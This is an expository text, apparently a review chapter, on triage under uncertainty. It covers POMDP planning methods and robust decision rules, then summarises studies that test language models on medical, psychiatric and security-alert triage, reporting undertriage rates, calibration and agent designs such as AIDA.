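One family of methods does most of its computation before the agent acts. A complete plan specifies what to do now and after each possible observation, and its expected cost is a linear function of the belief. An exact planner has to keep every plan that is best for some belief. Point-based value iteration keeps only the plans that are best at a chosen sample of beliefs, and improves them one step at a time. It can overestimate the minimum expected cost but never underestimates it. The quality of the resulting policy depends on how closely the sample resembles the beliefs the agent will actually have.

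A shortcut called QMDP takes less computation but assumes that the agent will know the true state after its next action. This is a bad assumption for triage, because an agent that was going to learn the truth anyway would have no reason to check. *Offline Belief State Planning* warns that QMDP can misjudge the value of actions that gather information, such as a driver looking over one shoulder before changing lanes.

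Online methods plan only from the belief the agent has now. The best-known is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010 and which *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes step by step. The agent stores its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. It picks one at random, supposes that it is the truth, and simulates what would happen next. At each point h in the simulation that it has visited before, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

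V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) ÷ N(ha))

Here V(ha) is the average return from that action so far, N(h) counts the visits to that point, N(ha) counts the uses of that action there, and c sets how much the agent explores. The second term favours actions that the agent has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a point not visited before, the agent continues with a simple default policy, such as acting at random, to get a rough estimate of the return. After many simulations, it takes the action with the highest average return, observes the real result, and starts simulating again from there.

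Sampling is slow to become accurate. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. Sampling is also especially likely to miss rare dangers. A state with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time, and the agent can't plan for a danger that isn't in its sample. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual way of refreshing the sample makes this worse, because it copies likely states, discards unlikely ones and never adds new ones. A designer could deliberately add rare but catastrophic states to the sample and give them small weights to match their low probability.

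Planning far ahead is also difficult. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that most online planners tend to do poorly beyond about 15 steps. Their planner groups actions into longer sequences, and they tested it on robot-movement problems that needed up to 3,000 steps of lookahead. An alarm-handling agent can use the same idea by treating "repair the server" as one step instead of ten one-minute steps.

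### Splitting the problem into parts

Designers can also shrink the problem by splitting the state into nearly independent parts. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) does this for a program that defends a small industrial network. The network has three computers that an attacker may have reached and two water tanks that the attacker wants to disrupt. Each computer can be in one of five conditions, each tank can be in one of two, and the attacker's last action can be any of 15, which makes 7,500 joint states. The program tracks the joint state with 500 particles, but the part that chooses a response receives only separate probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last action, which reduces its input from 7,500 numbers to 34.

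Splitting the agent's belief into a separate probability for each problem loses information about which problems occur together. An example adapted from Solinas and colleagues involves two servers. In one situation, exactly one server has failed, and it is equally likely to be either. In another, either both servers have failed or neither has, with equal probability. In both situations, each server has a 50% chance of having failed, so the separate probabilities are the same. But starting an emergency site that is useful only if both servers are down would be pointless in the first situation and right half the time in the second.

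Their own planner deals with this by learning a compact description of the belief that includes how pairs of variables vary together. It was competitive or better on all six configurations of the standard test problems they tried, while each of the four planners they compared it with did much worse on at least one. For alarms, a designer who knows the wiring can more simply keep the power fault as a separate variable. If the agent then considers the cases with and without a power fault separately, it can treat the alarms that depend on the fault as independent within each case.

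When the parts are independent, the agent can go back to scoring them separately. In a "restless bandit" problem, the agent can attend to only a few cases at a time, and each case keeps changing whether or not the agent attends to it. Peter Whittle proposed an index for such problems in 1988. Suppose the agent received a subsidy for every minute it left a case alone. The case's index is the subsidy at which attending to it and leaving it alone are equally good, and the agent attends to the cases with the highest indices.

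Whittle's index is attractive because the computation grows with the number of cases rather than the number of their combinations. It resembles the cµ rule, but it can account for cases that get worse, recover or become more uncertain while they wait. It doesn't work for every problem, since some cases have no consistent index. It also fails on the two power alarms unless the designer first combines them into one case.

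### ALARMS, an early planner for cockpit alerts

*ALARMS* (Carlin, Schurr and Marecki, 2012) describes an early attempt, in a project for NASA, to plan responses to several alarms at once. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how designers divided the problem. The team listed 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 underlying hazards, and recorded which subsystems could warn of each hazard and how urgently. They then used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to infer the hazards from the alerts. When two systems both warned of an altitude error, their warnings counted as a single hazard that was more certain and more urgent.

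The planner then divided the handling of each hazard between the pilot and the automation. The model gave a higher reward when the pilot handled a hazard, but assumed that this took longer. In one example with a 20-second deadline, the planner gave a weather hazard to the pilot if more than five seconds remained and relied more on automation after that. With two hazards and little time, it passed the less important one to the automation. During landing, when the model assumed a slower pilot, the planner shifted towards automation earlier.

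Between its two stages, ALARMS applied a threshold and passed on only the highest alert level for which there was evidence. The planner therefore treated each hazard as known and could not calculate whether a check was worth making, so ALARMS was not a full POMDP.

It also scaled poorly because the number of combinations grows so quickly. With four sensors and two hazards, finding the best plan took 40.5 seconds, although cautions, the mildest of the time-critical alerts, called for a response within 40 seconds. Carlin and colleagues expected to calculate the plans in advance and look them up in flight. But 20 hazards at five alert levels each have about 95 trillion combinations. A table limited to two hazards at a time would need only about 3,000 plans, but it would not cover an emergency with three.

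### When the probabilities are guesses

The main objection to this planning is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model" of how the world behaves, which nobody has for a hospital or a computer network. Le and Stadler estimated that measuring their observation probabilities in full would take about 100 million observations, or about a century at 30 seconds each. They instead collected 40,000 in 14 days and assumed that network traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. The resulting strategy did worse on an emulated network than in simulation. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise earlier work on network defence, arguing that researchers who test only in simulation rely heavily on the simulation's assumptions.

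The penalties are also guesses. Le and Stadler assign 10 units to each step in which a tank process is corrupted and 3 units to resetting it. With those values, a reset lowers the total expected penalty within one step if corruption is more than 30% likely. If they had chosen 20 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 15%.

In a simple queue, an error does little harm when two orders are almost equally good. In a POMDP, errors can build up because the agent uses the same estimates of sensor accuracy at every update. Suppose each power alarm has a 20% chance of going off when there is no fault, but the agent believes the chance is 10%. After one alarm, its belief that there is a fault is 32% when it should be 19%, and after two it is 81% when it should be 52%. Each independent alarm doubles the error in the odds, whereas a wrong prior distorts them only once.

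Three replies to the objection use a range instead of a single guess. Suppose the agent knows only that the infusion-pump server alarm (A) has a 5% to 25% chance of being real, with 10% as the best guess, but has reliable figures for the suspicious login (B) and the cooling fault (C). The table gives the expected harm of three orders. An order's regret is its expected harm minus that of the best order for the same probability.

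| Order | A is 5% likely | A is 10% likely | A is 25% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 74.1 | 116.6 | 244.1 | 29.5 |
| B, A, C | 88.1 | 125.6 | 238.1 | 23.5 |
| A, C, B | 114.6 | 139.6 | 214.6 | 40.5 |

An agent that works with sets of probabilities keeps the whole range and accepts only conclusions that hold throughout it. Here C, B, A is the best order if A's chance is below 16%, and A should go first if its chance is above 18%, so the range doesn't determine which order is best. The agent has to check A, escalate the decision to a person, or fall back on another rule. This approach avoids claiming more than the agent knows, but it may leave the agent undecided when time is short.

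An agent using a robust POMDP plans for the least favourable numbers in the range and minimises its loss under them, which puts A first. If A's chance is really 25%, this reduces the loss by 29.5 units compared with the original order. If the best guess of 10% is right, it increases the loss by 23 units, or about 20%. Planning can become even more cautious if the model lets the least favourable numbers change at every step.

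Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the order whose largest regret is smallest, which is B, A, C. At the best guess of A's probability, this order's expected harm is 9 units higher than the original order's, or about 8%. It is never more than 23.5 units worse than the best order, though it isn't itself the best for any value of A's probability. The same table would apply if that probability were known to be 10% but the harm from a failing server could be anything from 25 to 125 units a minute, because only the product of the two matters.

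Caution is especially awkward in triage because time spent guarding against one danger is taken from the others. The robust agent moves A to the front largely because it knows so little about A. If the range were 5% to 15%, A would stay last. An alarm from a poorly understood sensor can therefore take priority over well-understood alarms with higher expected harm.

An agent that will see many alarms can also treat the unknown figure as part of the hidden state, like the doubt about the shared sensor. It then learns from each case it resolves. For example, ten false server alarms in a row are about eleven times as likely if the true figure is 5% as if it is 25%. But this makes the state space larger, and someone still has to choose the starting belief.

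## Experiments with written cases

Someone has to give a planner its probabilities and penalties, but an agent built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, can recommend an action from a description of the situation. Any probabilities and penalties behind the recommendation are hidden, so researchers probe them with vignettes, short written cases for which experts have already settled the right answer. They can change one detail, such as a friend's reassuring remark, and see whether the recommendation changes. Much of this work is medical, because millions of people already ask chatbots whether they need a doctor.

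### ChatGPT Health and the asthma attack

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer service for health questions within a week of its launch on 7 January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which varied the patient's race and sex and whether the case included a misleading remark or an obstacle to getting care. For each of the resulting 960 cases, the service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer. For the other half, the "edge" cases, the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels.

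On the clear cases, the service did worst with the most and least urgent ones. In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also overstated the urgency in 83 of the 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home (65%), although it sent none of them to the emergency department. For the two middle levels of urgency, it was right 93% and 77% of the time.

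The 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes, each about either an asthma attack that an inhaler had not relieved or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The service undertriaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32, which together make 52% of the 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the service undertriaged none of those 128 responses. Across all 192 responses, it undertriaged 33, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of real emergencies that the service would miss, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers included.

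The explanations are more informative than the rate. In the asthma case, the service described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then played it down because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and the patient could still speak in full sentences. Proof is the wrong standard for triage, because an agent that demanded it would dismiss the hospital example's infusion-pump alarm, which is probably false but has the highest expected harm per minute.

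Irrelevant but reassuring information could also suppress a safeguard. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The service displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only the symptoms, but never when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

In the edge cases, the recommended level of care shifted in 32 of 240 responses with a remark by a friend or relative (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). The remarks had no significant effect on the clear cases. Some remarks were alarming instead of reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. In 30 of the 32 responses that shifted with a remark, the new recommendation was still one that the physicians accepted. The remarks seem to have tipped decisions that were already close, which is still a weakness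 if an intruder or a careless colleague can write a reassuring remark.

### The same cases in other formats

The test required the service to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how far such instructions cause the errors. They tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

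Their first study used 17 newly written scenarios. For one asthma case, they changed only the form of the answer, with 25 attempts per model in each form. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both forms.

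That result suggests that requiring a model to answer with a letter understates the competence it shows in free text. The second study, which used the original 60 vignettes, complicates this. The team rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Six models then answered in four formats. In the table, accuracy is the share of answers within the range that the original physicians accepted, and undertriage is the share of answers to the four emergency vignettes that recommended less urgent care than the emergency department.

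| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Undertriage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answer format hardly affected overall accuracy, but with either wording, undertriage of the emergencies at least doubled when the answer was free text instead of a letter. This is the opposite of what happened in the first study's asthma case.

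Much of the increase comes from how the free-text answers were graded. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, graded all of these answers, including their own, using only each answer's main recommendation. Every answer they counted as undertriage fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category. Yet the answers on ketoacidosis without laboratory results typically told the patient to test glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. Of the 720 answers to the patient-style messages, 60% made escalation depend on something the model didn't know, as did 34 of the 48 answers on the four emergency vignettes.

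In planning terms, such an answer is a short policy: check, then act on the result. Grading it as a delay ignores the check. Whether the policy is a good one depends on how long the check takes and whether the patient will do it, which a grader can't tell from a single message. Requiring a single-letter answer does have some practical basis. The software that pages a nurse needs a definite instruction, so an alarm-handling agent must eventually choose, though its designer can make "check first" one of the choices.

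The two teams' findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that one product, ChatGPT Health, in one month and under one set of instructions, repeatedly underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack that the study's physicians considered an emergency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured rate of undertriage depends heavily on how the model has to answer. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it was safe. They also can't tell how much of the change came from the advice and how much from the grading, because the models wrote a new answer for each format.

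The 52% and 17% are also not comparable, because the replication used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, and ChatGPT Health had undertriaged just one of those four variants. The newer models also often undertriaged the asthma attack without measurements, sending that patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt and in none with the patient-style message and free text. The physician who audited the replication doubted that "emergency" was the only defensible answer for this patient, so part of the 52% may reflect disagreement between doctors.

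### Poor judgement or a high threshold

A model can miss an emergency because it thinks an emergency unlikely, or because it considers a needless hospital visit too costly. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two explanations using the same vignettes. In one conversation they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In another they asked it for a recommendation. Comparing the answers reveals the threshold at which the model starts sending people to hospital, and with it the penalties implicit in its behaviour:

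threshold = cost of a needless referral ÷ (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral should be a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, probability of an emergency. If the two are equally bad, it should be 50%.

The models ranked the cases well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. This was also true of GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health. Decisions about whom to send to the emergency department differed far more. ChatGPT Health had sent 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the non-emergencies. The other models, when not told how bad each kind of error was, sent 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies.

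Yamin and colleagues then told the models in plain words how much worse a miss was than a needless referral. When told it was five or ten times worse, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more of the emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering a threshold normally produces more false alarms, so this result suggests that the default decisions had also made poor use of the model's own estimates. Consistent with this, the team reports that the threshold can't explain the whole gap.

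Instructions of this kind worked better with some models than others. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios, and the smallest models hardly adjusted unless they could reason at length first. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning that cases given a 30% chance of being emergencies didn't turn out to be emergencies 30% of the time. For a single yes-or-no decision, a hospital can work around this by choosing the threshold that performs best on cases its doctors have reviewed. Competing alarms are harder to handle because the cµ index multiplies probability by harm, so a model that overstates the chance of one kind of danger will move that danger ahead of others, even if it ranks cases well within each kind.

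The ranking results are limited because the emergencies were again the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes in 16 variants. The figures fell from 95% to 99% down to 88% to 94% on a larger set that included the textbook emergencies and all the edge cases that might have needed a hospital. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, where emergencies are rarer than the one in nine among these vignettes. If one case in a hundred were an emergency, a model that catches 97% of emergencies and refers 20% of everyone else would send about 20 people to hospital needlessly for each emergency it caught.

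### Confident mistakes

A test of psychiatric triage suggests that an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which alarms it should handle itself and which it should pass to a person. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. Of all their confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 misses, so escalating only the cases they called uncertain would have caught none of the misses.

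Of 786 wrong answers, 763 gave the case too much urgency. The chatbots put the vignettes in a similar order but set different thresholds between levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overtriage more. Yamin and colleagues found the same division between ranking and threshold. The form of the answer mattered less here than in the asthma case. When the researchers removed the definitions of the levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots recognised 96% of the emergencies, compared with 94% before.

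The chatbots missed these 23 cases for reasons similar to those in the asthma case. They often recognised that the person was deteriorating severely, but chose a lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. A missing sign is evidence against an emergency, but usually weaker evidence than the chatbots treated it as. Suppose that half of real emergencies show a certain sign and only 5% of other cases do. If the agent thought an emergency was 40% likely beforehand, the absence of the sign should lower that to 26%, which is still far above any sensible threshold for acting when a life is in danger.

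More recent models do better, though on different cases. In August 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues gave 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies, to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8-MAX (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*). The models received only the patient's message, in Chinese, and replied freely. Some messages deliberately included false reassurance. Depending on the model, 93% to 100% of the answers to emergencies recommended immediate emergency care, and at most 4% of the answers to other cases did. A rule of sending everyone to hospital would have missed no emergencies, but it would also have sent the 25 other patients.

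When Cai and colleagues submitted each vignette three times, all three answers agreed for 78% to 96% of the vignettes, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 underestimated the urgency of three of the 25 emergencies at least once each. One case that worried the doctors was a 58-year-old with diabetes, a low fever and a numb, swollen perineum, which may mean Fournier's gangrene, a fast-spreading infection. The model partly attributed the numbness to diabetic nerve damage and advised an appointment "today or tomorrow".

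Asking the model the same question several times can reduce missed emergencies. Claude's 93% means five misses in 75 answers, spread over three vignettes, so it can have missed at most one vignette all three times. An agent that asked three times and escalated if any answer called for emergency care would therefore have missed at most one of the 25 emergencies. It would have raised no false alarms on these cases, because Claude sent none of the other patients to the emergency department. This method triples the computation for every alarm and cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

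### When cases compete

A test that presents one patient at a time can show whether a model recognises danger, but an agent with several alarms also has to rank them. It could ask a language model which alarm in each pair is more urgent and combine the answers into an order. This works only if the answers are consistent. A model may rank the server alarm above the login alarm, the login alarm above the cooling fault, and the cooling fault above the server alarm, in which case no order matches all three answers.

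Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure such contradictions with an old statistic, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number)

Suppose a model compares five alarms in all ten pairs. One alarm wins four comparisons, two win two each, and two win one each. A set of three alarms is consistent if one of them beats the other two. The alarm with four wins does this in six triples, and each alarm with two wins does it in one, so eight of the ten possible triples are consistent and two are circular. Five alarms can produce at most five circular triples, so ζ is 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 0.6. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would make a quarter of all triples circular on average, which brings ζ close to zero on a long list.

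A ranking can also be free of contradictions and still useless. If a model picked a random order at the start of each run and answered every question in line with it, ζ would be a perfect 1, but the order would change from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well the rankings from two runs agreed. They tested three small open models on emergency department visits and on three groups of homeless people waiting for housing. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings on all four datasets but the most contradictions on three of them. Llama 3 8B produced the fewest contradictions on all four and the least stable rankings on two.

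These models are far behind current ones, so their ranking matters less than the pattern of their errors. More comparisons made the final order more stable, but the share of circular triples stayed roughly the same as the lists grew. In the standard mathematical model of pairwise choice, circular triples become rarer on longer lists, because most pairs are then far apart and easy to order. The steady share suggests that the language models contradicted themselves even about cases of very different urgency. Pokharel and colleagues recommend comparing every pair in a small sample first. If ζ is low, the judgements are unreliable, and collecting more won't help. If ζ is high but the order changes between runs, the agent needs more comparisons.

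Neither measure tests whether the order is right, since a model that always ranked patients alphabetically would score perfectly on both. Comparing pairs also takes time that an agent may not have. Thirty alarms make 435 pairs, which would take more than seven minutes at one second each. Estimating the probability and harm of each alarm takes only 30 judgements, and an order calculated from them can't be circular, though errors in the estimates can still make it wrong.

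### Splitting the decision and reviewing it

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulates a disaster in which patients compete more directly. Victims arrive over time and need hospital beds, but only five or eight are available at the start. In one arrangement, a single model judges how ill each patient is, allocates the beds and reviews its own decisions. In the other, nine copies of the model divide the work, so that four assess patients, three allocate beds and two review the decisions. Every patient has a twin with the same medical condition who differs in one irrelevant respect, such as nationality, and Arslan counts a decision as biased if the twins fare differently.

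Dividing the work made no measurable difference to the bias. Twins fared differently in 6.9% of pairs with the single model and 6.1% with the nine. Some of these differences may be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Dividing the work did lead to more objections in review. The single model objected to fewer than 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors objected to between 7% and 62%, depending on the rule they were checking. A high rate of objections doesn't prove that the objections were right, but an agent that almost never objects to its own decisions provides little protection.

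When the auditors could review everything, they examined all the biased decisions and caught 82% of them. When they could review only one decision per step, they examined 66% of the biased decisions and caught 86% of those. Their judgement was no worse, but 44% of the biased decisions went unnoticed. An audit queue is itself a triage problem, and first come, first served is a poor policy for it. Arslan then had the auditors start with the riskiest decisions, namely those that denied treatment or whose explanation mentioned a protected characteristic. This raised the share of biased decisions examined to 92% with no extra capacity.

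These percentages rest on few cases. They imply that the overloaded auditors examined 21 of 32 biased decisions in the original order and 22 of 24 in the new one. The rise in the share they caught, from 56% to 79%, was not statistically significant. The simulation used only one model, the older GPT-4o-mini. Still, queueing theory predicts the effect on coverage, and it would apply to human reviewers as well.

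### What written cases leave out

In a vignette, someone else has already collected and ordered the evidence. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, removed part of this help by giving six models conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in instalments. Most of the conversations were machine-written from hospital records. At each stage, the model could assign one of five urgency levels or wait for more of the conversation. The researchers scored agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors count more than small ones. With finished records, the models had scored between 0.59 and 0.70. When the models chose at which stage to decide, the best scored 0.295 on a sample of 50 conversations. Three experienced clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on the same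 sample.

The clinicians usually waited for the later parts of the conversation, while most models decided after a quarter or half of what followed the opening exchange. The scoring didn't reward early answers. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, made the models' answers worse at every later stage, but removing stretches from the middle made almost no difference. The models noticed the danger signs in the later turns when the researchers asked for them, but didn't use them well. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six as the conversation went on. If an agent updates its beliefs correctly, more evidence should on average raise that probability.

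Taking a vote among several models wouldn't solve this, because Srirag and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with the correct answer. Also, the nurse asked all the questions in these conversations, whereas an agent that monitors a network or a ward has to decide for itself which log to open or which sensor to query before it knows what it will find.

People are also unreliable sources. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when real users supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misread the first reply. The model sometimes focused on a single term or gave different answers to users who described similar symptoms.

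Several of these experiments let the models reason at length before each answer, but patients in written cases don't get worse while the model thinks. Kremer and de Véricourt's laboratory participants kept testing for too long when the queue was long. Vignettes presented one at a time have no queue, so they can't show whether a language model has the same fault.

Written cases also end with the answer, so they can't test whether people follow the advice. In one of the studies covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of the people whom an AI tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The tool may have been wrong, or the patients may have ignored it. In another study, 60% of the people who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it. If the same share of people followed correct advice, a tool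 that recognised 95% of emergencies would get only 57% of them to hospital.

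## Experiments in replayed, simulated and staged emergencies

Researchers can test how an agent searches for evidence and the consequences of its decisions by replaying recorded events, simulating a system that changes as the agent acts, or staging an attack on machines that nobody depends on. Computer security suits all three methods because a team can restore the network afterwards and run the same attack again.

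### ALERT-BENCH

In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network, junior analysts look into each alert and either dismiss it or escalate it for deeper investigation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave this job to language models. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working alarm system. They tested agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were caused by the attack and 1,022 by ordinary activity, such as people logging in to their email.

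An agent received one alert at a time and no other evidence. It could search the logs for related alerts, a particular user or address, or unusual patterns, and then had to escalate or dismiss the alert. The team compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is well behind the best current ones. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

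| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises its own decision, then revises it | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
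| Chain-of-Verification | Asks and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. It also used the fewest tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), at about 5,000 per alert, compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

These misses are counted per alert, and all 225 alerts came from one campaign, most of them from scans of a web server. An analyst who received even a few of the 134 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt escalated would probably have found the scans. The miss rate per alert matters more for an attack that sets off only one or two alarms.

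### Why the agents missed attacks

Agents usually dismissed an attack when their searches found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which every search returned nothing, but 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively.

Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Since 18.0% of all the alerts were attacks, these dismissals were no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

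Finding nothing in a search, like a missing sign in the psychiatric cases, is weak evidence against a danger if real dangers often leave nothing to find. Suppose an alert has an 18% chance of being real. If a search would find records for 90% of attacks and 20% of harmless alerts, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3%. If it would find records for only 30% of attacks and still 20% of harmless alerts, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 16%. None of the five methods made the agent consider how likely its search was to find records of a real attack.

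ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. Part of this gap may reflect harder cases, since some attacks leave few traces. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar shares of attacks once they had found something, 69.7% and 72.4%, and ReAct more often ended up finding nothing. Further searching did harm when the agent treated each empty result as a sign that there was no attack.

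Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and introducing errors in 79, mostly by turning correct dismissals into false alarms. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced errors in 132, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and only reinterpreted those it had. These agents objected to their own decisions more often than the single model in Arslan's disaster simulation, which almost never did, but their objections were usually wrong.

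Running a separate investigation helped more than reviewing the first one. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88.4%), leaving only the 26 that all five missed, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts. A majority vote has the opposite effect, which is why Self-Consistency raised only three false alarms but missed more than half of the attack alerts.

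An agent should check more carefully before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, because a dismissal is usually final, whereas an escalated alert gets a second look. These agents did not take more care over dismissals. For every method, the average number of searches before a dismissal was within about 25% of the number before an escalation. With four of the five methods, the agents had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one.

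### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to correct these faults. It divides the work between three language-model agents and an ordinary program, all of which use a shared ledger. They can add entries to the ledger but can't change or delete them. AIDA handles an alert in four steps:

1. **Investigate.** An agent called the Strategist decides what to look for. The program runs each search and records whether it found something, found nothing or failed to run.
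2. **Commit.** After at most five searches, the Strategist must state a verdict, cite its evidence and give its confidence.
3. **Challenge.** A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, or it can agree.
4. **Judge.** A third agent weighs the verdict and the challenge against the ledger. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. To dismiss, it needs a positive innocent explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. If important evidence is missing, it can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

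In one case, a user's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist decided with 95% confidence that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together to be a person's. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

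AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, though this rate has some statistical uncertainty. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier methods. Almost all the extra work for analysts was justified, because 218 of the 230 were attacks. A perfect agent would have escalated only the 225 attacks, or 18.0% of the total.

### What reduced the misses

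AIDA's debate between agents reduced false alarms but did not cause the fall in misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had wanted to dismiss, so the Strategist had already identified all 218 attacks that AIDA caught. The Judge never ordered a second round of searches in this test.

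A smaller comparison on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, supports this reading. The Strategist alone and the full system each missed four attacks. The full system raised one false alarm, compared with five for the Strategist alone, but used more than five times as many tokens. False alarms rose to nine when the Adversary made the final decision, so the Judge was worth including if the system had an Adversary.

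The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the improvement. They say that dismissal is the higher-stakes decision, that a missed attack is much worse than a needless escalation, and that finding no related events doesn't show that an alert is harmless. Yamin and colleagues similarly found that telling a model how bad each error was changed its medical referrals. But no test separated the effect of these instructions from that of AIDA's other changes, such as the way the program labels an empty result.

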